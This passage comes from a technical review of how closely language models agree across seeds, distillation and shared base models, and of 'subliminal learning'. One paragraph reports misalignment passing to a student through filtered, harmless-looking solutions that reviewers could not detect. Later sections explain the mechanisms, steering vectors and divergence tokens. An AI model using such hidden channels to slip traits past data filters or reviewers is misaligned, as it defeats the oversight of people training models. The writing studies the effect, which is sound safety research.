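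Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the same models when they compared whole probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At first every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability, so the runs hardly differed. They grew closer still while they learned how common each word is, then moved sharply apart when they started to use context. After that they slowly came together again. The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. All of them kept getting better at predicting text, even while they were moving apart.

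The runs also reconverged unevenly. They came to agree well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they ended further apart than before any training. This counts against the reply, because rare words are mildly off-distribution inputs.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that scale can either shrink or widen the spread between runs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some of the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, with randomly initialized ones and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each model. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not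 learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or better. All of the larger model's runs scored around 25% or above. The split was not visible in the loss on the training mixture.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another experiment, in which they trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on a sentence like "My unicorn that can swim does sing", where the second produces the nonsensical "Can my unicorn that swim does sing?" Models with three layers followed neither rule consistently, and their scores clustered around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

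Any two models that score 70% must agree on at least 40% of the test sentences, but two six-layer models that have learned different rules agree on none. The larger models could disagree completely because each was more consistent. Even when all the other sentences in the training data favoured the main-clause rule, some runs learned the other one.

These results are consistent with each other if scale mainly helps a model learn a skill or rule fully. If small models vary because some fail to learn a skill, larger ones should vary less. But when the data support two complete rules, a larger model may learn either one more thoroughly, and only the data or a stronger bias can make the choice reliable. Pretraining doesn't always remove the variation between runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned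 a pretrained vision model five times to tell whether two shapes were identical. Four of the runs generalized almost perfectly to new kinds of object, and the fifth did much worse.

Fine-tuning for ordinary helpfulness gives a milder example. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and found that fine-tuning made the models' answers more harmful in every case. The size of the increase varied by seed. In the most extreme case, a model with a billion weights scored 0.73 on a harmfulness scale with one seed and 0.82 with another.

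For refusals, Chang and colleagues measured a gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only the data of 0.20 at 150 million weights, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at a billion. If scale closes this gap, it does so slowly. Evidence from larger models is scarce because repeated pretraining takes so much computing. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten runs with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate models from that set are not public.

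## How closely students match teachers of the same design

A student trained on a teacher's answers should agree with that teacher more often than a model from a second training run would. The most favourable case is self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture and size. The student can then copy the teacher exactly, because with the teacher's weights it would give identical outputs on every input.

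Stanton and colleagues tested how closely students match teachers of the same design. They worked mainly with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and with ResNet image classifiers, whose names include the number of layers. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs, called soft labels, and not from the true labels. Even so, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student agreed with its teacher on 85.5%. A small text classifier that sorted film reviews as positive or negative agreed with its teacher on 86.5%.

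These students were competent, and the ImageNet student was slightly more accurate than its teacher (75.3% against 74.8%). Each student was also large enough to match its teacher, since the two were the same size.

### The control student

To separate copying from general competence, Stanton and colleagues used the control described earlier, a second student distilled from a different teacher. If $t$ is the first teacher, $s$ its own student and $s'$ this control student, the agreement due to copying is roughly

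$$A(t,s) - A(t,s')$$

This difference was often small. Many control students, which had learned to imitate a different teacher, agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own student did. The two teachers had the same architecture and had learned the same task, so they shared the correct answers and probably many typical mistakes, which a student of either one learns. Only a teacher's individual quirks can distinguish its own student from the controls. In many of these experiments the teacher was an average of three or five networks, and averaging probably cancels some of those quirks.

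The control students lend some support to the reply from similar learning, since they show that similar learners agree on many ordinary images without any contact. But the control students also suggest that distillation adds little to that agreement. If two similar learners would differ on some kind of input, training one on the other's answers to ordinary inputs may not make them agree on it.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, put numbers on the effect with two other controls. All their models began from the teacher's random start. The first control was a plain copy, trained on the true labels in a different order from the teacher. The second went through the same procedure as a distilled student, but in place of the teacher's probabilities it had a target that gave every class the same probability.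 The table shows how often each kind of model disagreed with the teacher on test data, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Distilled student | Plain copy | Student with uninformative target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Spoken commands | 11.4% | 14.4% | 12.5% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 15.1% | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| The same photographs, teacher trained on distorted versions | 13.6% | 19.6% | 19.5% |

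On house numbers, a target with no information about the teacher did as well as the teacher's own outputs. On spoken commands, the same kind of target accounted for more than half of the improvement over a plain copy. Only the last row shows a large effect that must come from the teacher.

The teachers in the last two rows differ in how well they fit their training data. The first classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with almost complete confidence, so its outputs on those images contained little beyond the true labels. The second trained on randomly distorted images and got only 84% right in training, though it did better on the test. Its outputs were less certain, so they probably gave the student more information about how that teacher judged an image.

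Most of the added agreement in the last row was on images that the teacher got wrong. Agreement on those images rose by about 12 percentage points over the better control, much more than on images the teacher got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern, because distillation can pass on a teacher's faults more readily than its strengths. Copying also has the most room to increase agreement on these images, since competent models already agree on most of the correct answers.

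### Two ways to start from the teacher's weights

Because every model in that experiment had the same random start, it can't show whether the start itself made a difference. Stanton and colleagues tested this directly with ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100. Some students began from the same random weights as the teacher, and others from fresh random weights, with ten runs of each:

| Student's starting weights | Agreement with teacher on test images | Average Kullback–Leibler divergence |
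|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | 77.2% | 0.836 |
| The teacher's random start | 77.1% | 0.838 |

Individual runs varied by about 0.3 percentage points, so a benefit of even half a point would probably have been visible. Students with the teacher's random start had internal activations slightly more similar to the teacher's (0.951 against 0.939 in the first part of the network, where 1 is a perfect match), but their answers were no closer to the teacher's. The test used ordinary images, so it doesn't rule out an effect on unfamiliar ones.

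The second test used the mixture of trained teacher weights and fresh random weights described earlier. With a teacher share of up to 0.25, the student settled on a solution with a higher loss and disagreed with the teacher on many images. With a share of 0.375 or more, it agreed with the teacher on nearly 100% of the training images, and almost no results fell between these two outcomes.

The explanation involves the shape of the loss, which can be pictured as a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. Training moves the network downhill. A basin is a low region surrounded by higher ground. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, define a basin more strictly. They require that the loss be about the same at most points in the region, that the straight line between any two of its points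 stay inside it, and that the loss rise just beyond its edge.

Gradient descent follows the local slope, so once a network is well inside one basin it rarely crosses into another. The sudden change between 0.25 and 0.375 suggests that the edge of the teacher's basin lay between those values. A student that started inside the basin reached the teacher's solution, while one that started outside reached a worse solution, even though it was trained to match the teacher's exact output. The teacher's own random start was also outside, in the sense that a new run from it usually led to a different basin, because the random choices made during training are enough to separate two runs from the same starting point.

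### Missing information and failed optimization

A student can disagree with its teacher on test images for two reasons. The training images may not contain enough information to identify the teacher's function, as with the bank's student that learned to check the amount. Or training may fail to reproduce the teacher's answers even on the images that the student practised on. Stanton and colleagues call the first a problem of identifiability and the second a problem of optimization. Comparing agreement on training and test images gives a rough way to separate them:

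$$1 - A_{\text{test}} = (1 - A_{\text{train}}) + (A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}})$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement that remains on the training images, and the second is the extra disagreement on new ones.

Nearly all of the ResNet-20 student's disagreement with its teacher was already present on the training images. The two agreed on about 79% of training images and 77% of test images. The student had the teacher's exact probabilities for the training images, so missing information can't explain the 21% disagreement there. A lack of capacity can't explain it either, because the student had the same design and would have matched the teacher perfectly with the teacher's weights. Increasing the training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement only to 83.3%, and the last 4,000 passes added only about two points. Switching to Adam, another common training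 method, made the match worse.

The ResNet-56 student, by contrast, could match its teacher almost perfectly on ordinary training images but still disagreed with it on more than 20% of test images. When Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic photographs from an image generator to the training data, agreement on the training images fell to 95%. Agreement on the test images rose but stayed below 80%, more than 15 points lower than on the training images. They conclude that optimization is the root cause of low fidelity. That fits the ResNet-20 results well, but for ResNet-56, missing information seems to account for more of the disagreement.

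Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, then distilled one student on that half and another on the unused half. The student distilled on the unused half matched its teacher better on the test set, although it was less accurate. A teacher's predictions on images it was trained on are close to the true labels, so they provide less information about how it generalizes than its predictions on new images.

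Images that reveal more about the teacher can also be harder to match. When Stanton and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, agreement between student and teacher on those images fell to 60% in self-distillation. In a related experiment where the teacher was an average of five networks, the same changes led to better test agreement than several milder ones that were easier to match in training. But adding random noise or pictures of house numbers to the CIFAR-100 images lowered test agreement. Prompts from outside the usual range may therefore reduce fidelity on ordinary inputs. The experiment did not measure whether they improve it on unusual ones.

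A student can match its teacher almost perfectly when it has enough data and the network is small enough to train well. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early network for reading handwriting, on only 200 handwritten digits, and it got 14% to 16% of the test digits wrong. They then trained an identical network on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to about 698,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough of these extra images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

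### How fidelity changes with more data

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, looked at whether enough data would bring larger networks to the same point. They used a synthetic extension of CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with ten classes, which let them give students up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had trained on. As the dataset grew, agreement on training images and agreement on test images approached the same value. The gap between them shrank roughly as

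$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of the student's training images and $c$ depends on the networks. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as much data.

Both approached a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than its teacher. This fits the explanation with two causes, since more data gradually supplies the missing information but the optimization problem remains. The exact value is less certain, because Lanzillotta and colleagues did not tune the training settings for these networks and warn that some were a poor fit. The formula also applies only to test images from the same source as the training images.

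Results with small datasets are more encouraging for distillation. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a network trained on the true labels reached 35% accuracy, while a student of the same design reached 61% when trained on soft labels from a teacher that had learned from all the images. Softening the true labels without a teacher added less than half a point, so the improvement came from the teacher's particular probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with hard labels reduced the benefit.

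Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy from distillation also tended to gain most in agreement with the teacher. Soft labels can therefore pass on some of what a teacher learned from examples its student was not trained on. In these experiments the missing examples were more images of the same general kind, which makes the task easier than passing on a rule for a situation absent from the student's data.

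### Fidelity in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured agreement between students and teachers in the Qwen and LLaMA families of language models. Each student had the same general design and developer as its teacher but was smaller, so no setting of its weights is known to match the teacher exactly. They compared students before and after distillation. The "before" students had already had ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task.

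Distillation usually raised agreement, and it did so most for the smallest students. For a Qwen student with 0.5 billion weights and a teacher with 14 billion, agreement on final answers rose from 73.7% to 84.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. On AddSub, another such set, it rose from 71.4% to 81.8%. But the students also became more accurate, so some increase was bound to follow. The table compares agreement with the product of the two models' accuracies, which is roughly what independent errors would give:

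| Test | Agreement before | Expected from accuracy | Agreement after | Expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 73.7% | 73.3% | 84.7% | 83% to 88% |
| AddSub | 71.4% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 70% to 75% |

The ranges cover Ramesh and colleagues' three distillation methods. On MultiArith, the higher accuracy can explain the entire increase in agreement. On AddSub, agreement exceeded the level expected from accuracy by about 5 points before distillation and by 7 to 12 points afterwards, so the student may have picked up some of the teacher's particular tendencies.

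The reasoning behind the answers matched less closely. Ramesh and colleagues scored the overlap in wording between the two models' written solutions from 0 to 100. For the same pair of models, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose only from 47.3 to 51.4. In one example, a student reached the teacher's answer by completely different steps. In another, it followed the teacher's steps but calculated 28 × 4 as 56. Agreement on final answers is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned the teacher's method, and a student with a different method might give different answers to less familiar problems.

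### Why copies of one base model stay close

Most of the image classifiers described here started from random weights, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models from a pretrained base. Research on basins suggests that sharing a pretrained base is a much stronger form of shared initialization.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from identical weights, changing only the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. They then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. If $E(W)$ is the error rate of a network with weights $W$, the height of the barrier between the copies is

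$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \frac{E(W_1)+E(W_2)}{2}$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero, which Frankle and colleagues defined as less than two percentage points.

When the copies separated at the start of training, only a small network for handwritten digits passed this test. For all the larger networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. This helps explain why Stanton and colleagues' students gained so little from starting with the teacher's random initial weights. But the copies only had to train together briefly, for 3% of training with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. By then, the shared training had determined which connected region both copies would reach.

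Fine-tuned models share a far longer history, since they separate only after pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-50 networks from one pretrained model on drawings, photographs and chest X-rays, and found no barrier within a pair. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when they began from the same random weights. On clip art, the distance between the final weights was 178 for two fine-tuned networks and 822 for two trained from scratch. The fine-tuned pairs also had fewer images that one network got right and the other got wrong.

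*Task Vector Descent* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Fine-tuned versions of one model differ only by a comparatively small final adjustment, so averaging their weights is more likely to produce a working model than averaging the weights of independently trained models. According to the paper, the large number of weights in modern models probably helps too, but neither factor guarantees that averaging will work for every pair.

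This suggests that a student with the same base model as its teacher starts much closer to the teacher's solution than one that shares only the teacher's random initialization. It may be more like Stanton and colleagues' students that started with a large share of the teacher's trained weights. This is an inference, because none of these fine-tuning studies distilled one copy into another.

A shared basin is also imperfect evidence of shared behaviour. Frankle and colleagues counted how many images their pairs of networks classified differently. For full networks, the number stayed about the same whether or not there was a barrier between the copies. Among networks with most of their weights removed, copies without a barrier agreed more often. Two such ResNet-20 copies differed on about 350 of 10,000 test images when there was no barrier between them, compared with about 1,100 when there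 was one. Part of that drop came from better accuracy, but the copies also became more alike relative to the most they could have differed.

A loss barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, moves a network in the loss landscape without changing its answers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes how researchers can sometimes remove nearly all of the barrier between independently trained networks by matching their units first. Even without this matching, a curved path of low loss often connects two such networks.

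The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT shared a base model but still differed widely on subject-object swaps, so a common base model does not ensure similar behaviour. A student fine-tuned from its teacher's base model could also differ from the teacher on such sentences if its training prompts contained none of them.

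## Traits passed on through unrelated data

Most of the students described so far trained on the same kind of task as their teachers, so some agreement was likely. But a student can also pick up a trait of its teacher from data on an unrelated subject. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found this effect in language models and named it in *Subliminal Learning*. It directly supports the reply from similar learning, because the student changes on prompts unrelated to its training data. The size of the change depends heavily on what the two models share.

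### From lists of numbers to a favourite animal

Cloud and colleagues make the teacher and the student from the same language model. To create the teacher, they either fine-tune the model or give it a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it, for example, to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes every continuation that isn't just numbers in the required format. To create the student, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining continuations, without the system prompt. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

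Cloud and colleagues compared the student's answers with those of the original model and of a control student, which they trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction. They needed the control because fine-tuning on any data can change which animal a model names. The student named the teacher's animal much more often than either of the other two models did. They got similar results with favourite trees, and with teachers that wrote code or worked through mathematics problems instead of continuing number lists.

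The trait can also be harmful. In one experiment the teacher was a misaligned model, meaning one that gives harmful answers to a wide range of questions. It wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Cloud and colleagues read many training examples and used language models to look for the hidden traits, but neither method detected them reliably.

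The effect was large in two replications that used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 2.0% of answers before training. After training on 10,000 number lists from a cat-loving copy of itself, it did so in 67.7%, averaged over six runs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested favourite politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

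Cloud and colleagues then gave the teacher and student different base models. When the teacher was based on GPT-4.1 nano, a student based on the same model picked up the teacher's preference from its numbers, but a student based on Qwen2.5 did not. The preference also failed to transfer between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers think OpenAI probably trained from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights. If so, the preference transferred only between models that started from the same weights.

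The 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition slightly more loosely, requiring that the base models be the same or "behaviourally matched". *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes the only case in the original work where a trait crossed between architectures. In that case, the researchers had first distilled the student from the teacher. A student that already imitates its teacher broadly may therefore not need the teacher's weights to pick up a trait.

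### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input.

The core of the argument is short. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work out a more detailed version for networks with two separate sets of outputs. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher take one small step of size $\varepsilon$ to reduce its own loss $L_T$, which might measure how badly it recognizes digits:

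$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

The student is still at $\theta_0$. We pick any input $x$ and train the student to match the teacher's output on it, using half the squared difference as the loss. Let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output at $x$. Because the teacher has moved only slightly, its output differs from the student's by about $J(\theta_T - \theta_0)$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

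$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,(\theta_T - \theta_0)$$

To see whether this step points towards the teacher, we take its inner product with the teacher's own movement:

$$(\theta_T - \theta_0)\cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\|J(\theta_T - \theta_0)\|^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its output on $x$ unchanged, to this level of approximation. And since the teacher moved in the direction that reduces $L_T$, the student's step reduces $L_T$ too:

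$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|J(\theta_T - \theta_0)\|^2 \le 0$$

The student gets slightly better at the teacher's task even if $x$ has nothing to do with that task.

This proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If the student had started from other weights, the gap between the two outputs would mostly reflect the unrelated starting points, and the student's step could point towards or away from the teacher's weights. The proof also assumes that both models take a single small step and that the student sees the teacher's full output. The last assumption is easy to relax because the steps from many sampled tokens average out to the step from the full probabilities.

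Real experiments break the theorem's other assumptions. Teachers and students train for many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement that does not guarantee later steps will stay aligned. More training makes the teacher easier to tell apart from its starting point, which strengthens the signal at first, but it can also shrink the share of the teacher's change that a student can recover. A teacher that has only a system prompt fits the proof even less well, because its weights haven't changed.

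Even where the theorem holds exactly, it specifies only the direction in which a student moves, not how far. A student could move in that direction at every step and still stop far short of its teacher.

### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a much simpler setting, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only the first ten outputs, but the spare outputs also change because the layers below them change. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher. It sees only images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's three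 spare outputs on them.

The student is never trained on digits or on outputs that represent them. The students still classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly, with individual runs between 26% and 76%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Hinton and colleagues' student, by contrast, was trained on digits other than 3, with the teacher's probability of "3" for each.

Kitkana and Arora also measured how well each training step agreed with the theorem. On average, 78% of a student's steps pointed in a direction that would improve its digit reading. The agreement was very slight, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed this component from every step that had it, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the students matched the teacher's spare outputs just as well as before.

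This is a small example of the finite-prompt problem. Two kinds of student fit the training data equally well, but one correctly classifies more than half the digits and the other classifies none correctly. The loss doesn't favour the first kind, yet ordinary gradient descent from the teacher's random initialization reaches it every time. So when the training data don't determine how a student generalizes, sharing the teacher's initialization can make it generalize like the teacher.

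In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, student models that began from the teacher's random initialization agreed with the teacher no more than other students did. But these students were trained on the teacher's class probabilities for real photographs, so they could learn the task directly from the data. An effect as weak as the one Kitkana and Arora measured would probably make little difference in that setting.

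The digit student is also a poor copy of its teacher. If the teacher gets 95% of the digits right and the student gets 55% right, they must disagree on at least 40% of them.

### Whether a shared base model is necessary

Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) ran the most thorough test of what teacher and student need to share. They used Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, including repeated pretraining runs from the PolyPythias collection, and OLMo models with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write number lists, and trained students on the filtered lists. Then they measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name when prompted for a favourite.

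Every student had a matching control, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student's probability was higher than that of *every* control. The gains below are in percentage points over the matching control, and the medians cover only the runs that passed this test:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
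|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same random start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
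| OLMo, different random start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different random start and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Some transfer occurred in every row. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 runs beat every control, and chance alone would produce more than 229 only one time in 20. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one makes a large difference. When two Pythia models had different random initializations and data orders, only 19% of the students beat every control, and half of those gained less than a percentage point.

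Sharing random starting weights had mixed effects on its own. Transfer was clearly stronger between Pythia models that shared them, but sharing them made no visible difference among the OLMo models, much as Chang and colleagues found for refusals. Tang and colleagues discovered that some PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they retrained two models to make the comparison possible.

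Transfer also depends on more than the similarity between teacher and student. Tang and colleagues saved versions of models at 13 points in pretraining and tried each as teacher and as student. Some were good teachers but poor students. One teacher made from a version of Pythia-160M had more effect on later versions than on the one it came from. The product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close together the two versions were, accounted for about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

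The advantage of a shared base model seemed to disappear in experiments with soft labels, which used on-policy distillation and had the student continue passages of ordinary text. Students came to favour the teacher's favourite animal whether or not the two models shared a random initialization, data order or training text, and pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher had more effect than one made from the student's own base model.

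However, these soft labels include the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position, even in text that never mentions animals. The student can learn a teacher's preference for that word directly from these probabilities. To check this, Tang and colleagues used a loss that covered only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and removed 43 tokens for animal names from it. Transfer within one model fell sharply, though some remained. In a similar test of transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one, almost none remained. Most of the cross-model result therefore seems to be ordinary soft-label distillation, which doesn't need shared weights.

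There are other reasons for caution about the size of these effects. The traits were simple preferences for animals, trees and colours, and most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights. The strongest hard-label transfer between different Pythia models often came after unusually long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The OLMo students lost very little of this ability.

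Blank and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. They tried three animals in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs, and the rate for tigers fell in both directions. They also trained Qwen2.5 models of other sizes on number lists from the cat-loving 7-billion-weight teacher:

| Student | Names the cat before training | Names the cat after training |
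|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion weights | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 billion weights, same base model as the teacher | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion weights | 1.4% | 2.1% |

These models have the same developer and general design, but only the 7-billion-weight student shares the teacher's weights. Belonging to the same family did almost nothing to help this trait pass from teacher to student.

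The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students with many training settings and looked for an excess of successes, whereas Blank and colleagues tested six combinations of animal and direction between Qwen and OLMo. If each combination had a 14% chance of success, all six would fail about 40% of the time. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports a small but real effect. A Llama student in that paper named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training, and in a few percent of answers after training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. Each setting had only one run, but smaller runs showed the same gap.

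Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee transfer either. When van der Weijden and colleagues gave teacher and student the same base model, they found strong transfer in Qwen, weaker transfer in Gemma and almost none in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did.

A negative result can mean just that the training settings were wrong. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found one. Nief and colleagues also reported that the effect needs LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that learns a small adjustment to the weights instead of changing them all. The effect was strongest for adjustments of moderate complexity and vanished when they trained every weight. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*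 (2026) disputes this, reporting that full fine-tuning also works with a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues got it to work in Pythia-160M as well. Ministral and some of the cross-model pairs might show the effect with other settings.

Preferences for particular animals are especially hard to pass between different models through number lists, because the numbers have no meaning related to animals. Filtered prose can pass preferences from one model family to another, and ordinary task answers may pass on dispositions in a similar way.

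### How numbers can carry a preference

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, partly to explain why the base model matters so much. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal to divergence tokens, the rare tokens in a number list where a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would choose differently. Brockers and colleagues put them at around 5% of the data. When Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it too.

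This shows where the signal is but doesn't explain how training on it makes a student love cats. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors. A language model processes text as long lists of internal numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can change the model's behaviour in a consistent way. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the instruction to love cats caused in the teacher's activations, then the average change that fine-tuning caused in the student's. The two changes pointed in similar directions.

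Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while keeping the instruction stopped the teacher's numbers from passing on the preference. The numbers did pass it on when the steering vector replaced the instruction. Undoing the change in the trained student removed more than half of its new behaviour.

On this account, a cat vector makes a model more likely to talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that depends on that model's weights. A student with the same weights can predict the altered numbers better by learning the same vector, which also makes it more likely to talk about cats. In a different model, the cat vector changes the numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found, for instance, that adding OLMo's own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

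Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, reached a similar conclusion without a teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed a model's favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs of the same design with different seeds or data orders. If the link between "713" and elephants comes from accidents of pretraining, a separately pretrained student will usually have a different link or none.

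It isn't clear how much of the signal lies in individual numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random according to how often the teacher began a list with each one. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments, shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. In those models, the order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, seems to matter more.

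Brockers and colleagues went back to the digit network to find out which weights the teacher and student have to share. A student with new random weights in its hidden layers, the ones between input and output, could still learn from noise to read digits if there were enough spare outputs. This also worked when the student had an extra layer, one layer fewer, or a different type of architecture. The student did need output layers compatible with the teacher's. With a fresh random layer for the digit outputs, it never did better than chance.

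The spare outputs depend on the teacher's last hidden layer in a fixed way, so a student that matches them on enough inputs has to build a similar hidden layer. The shared digit layer can then produce the answer from it. So very different networks can transmit a trait if they share the right small part. Brockers and colleagues expect the idea to extend to language models, where models of one family sometimes have similar output layers. But Blank and colleagues' Qwen models of different sizes showed no such transfer, so any similarity between their output layers was not enough. The steering-vector account is also incomplete, because it does not explain the digit experiment. When Blank and colleagues let the digit student learn only the equivalent of a steering vector, it stayed close to chance.

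### How far the student moves

All these experiments test whether a trait becomes more common in the student. Agreement with the teacher is a much stricter standard, and a student can show the trait more often without meeting it.

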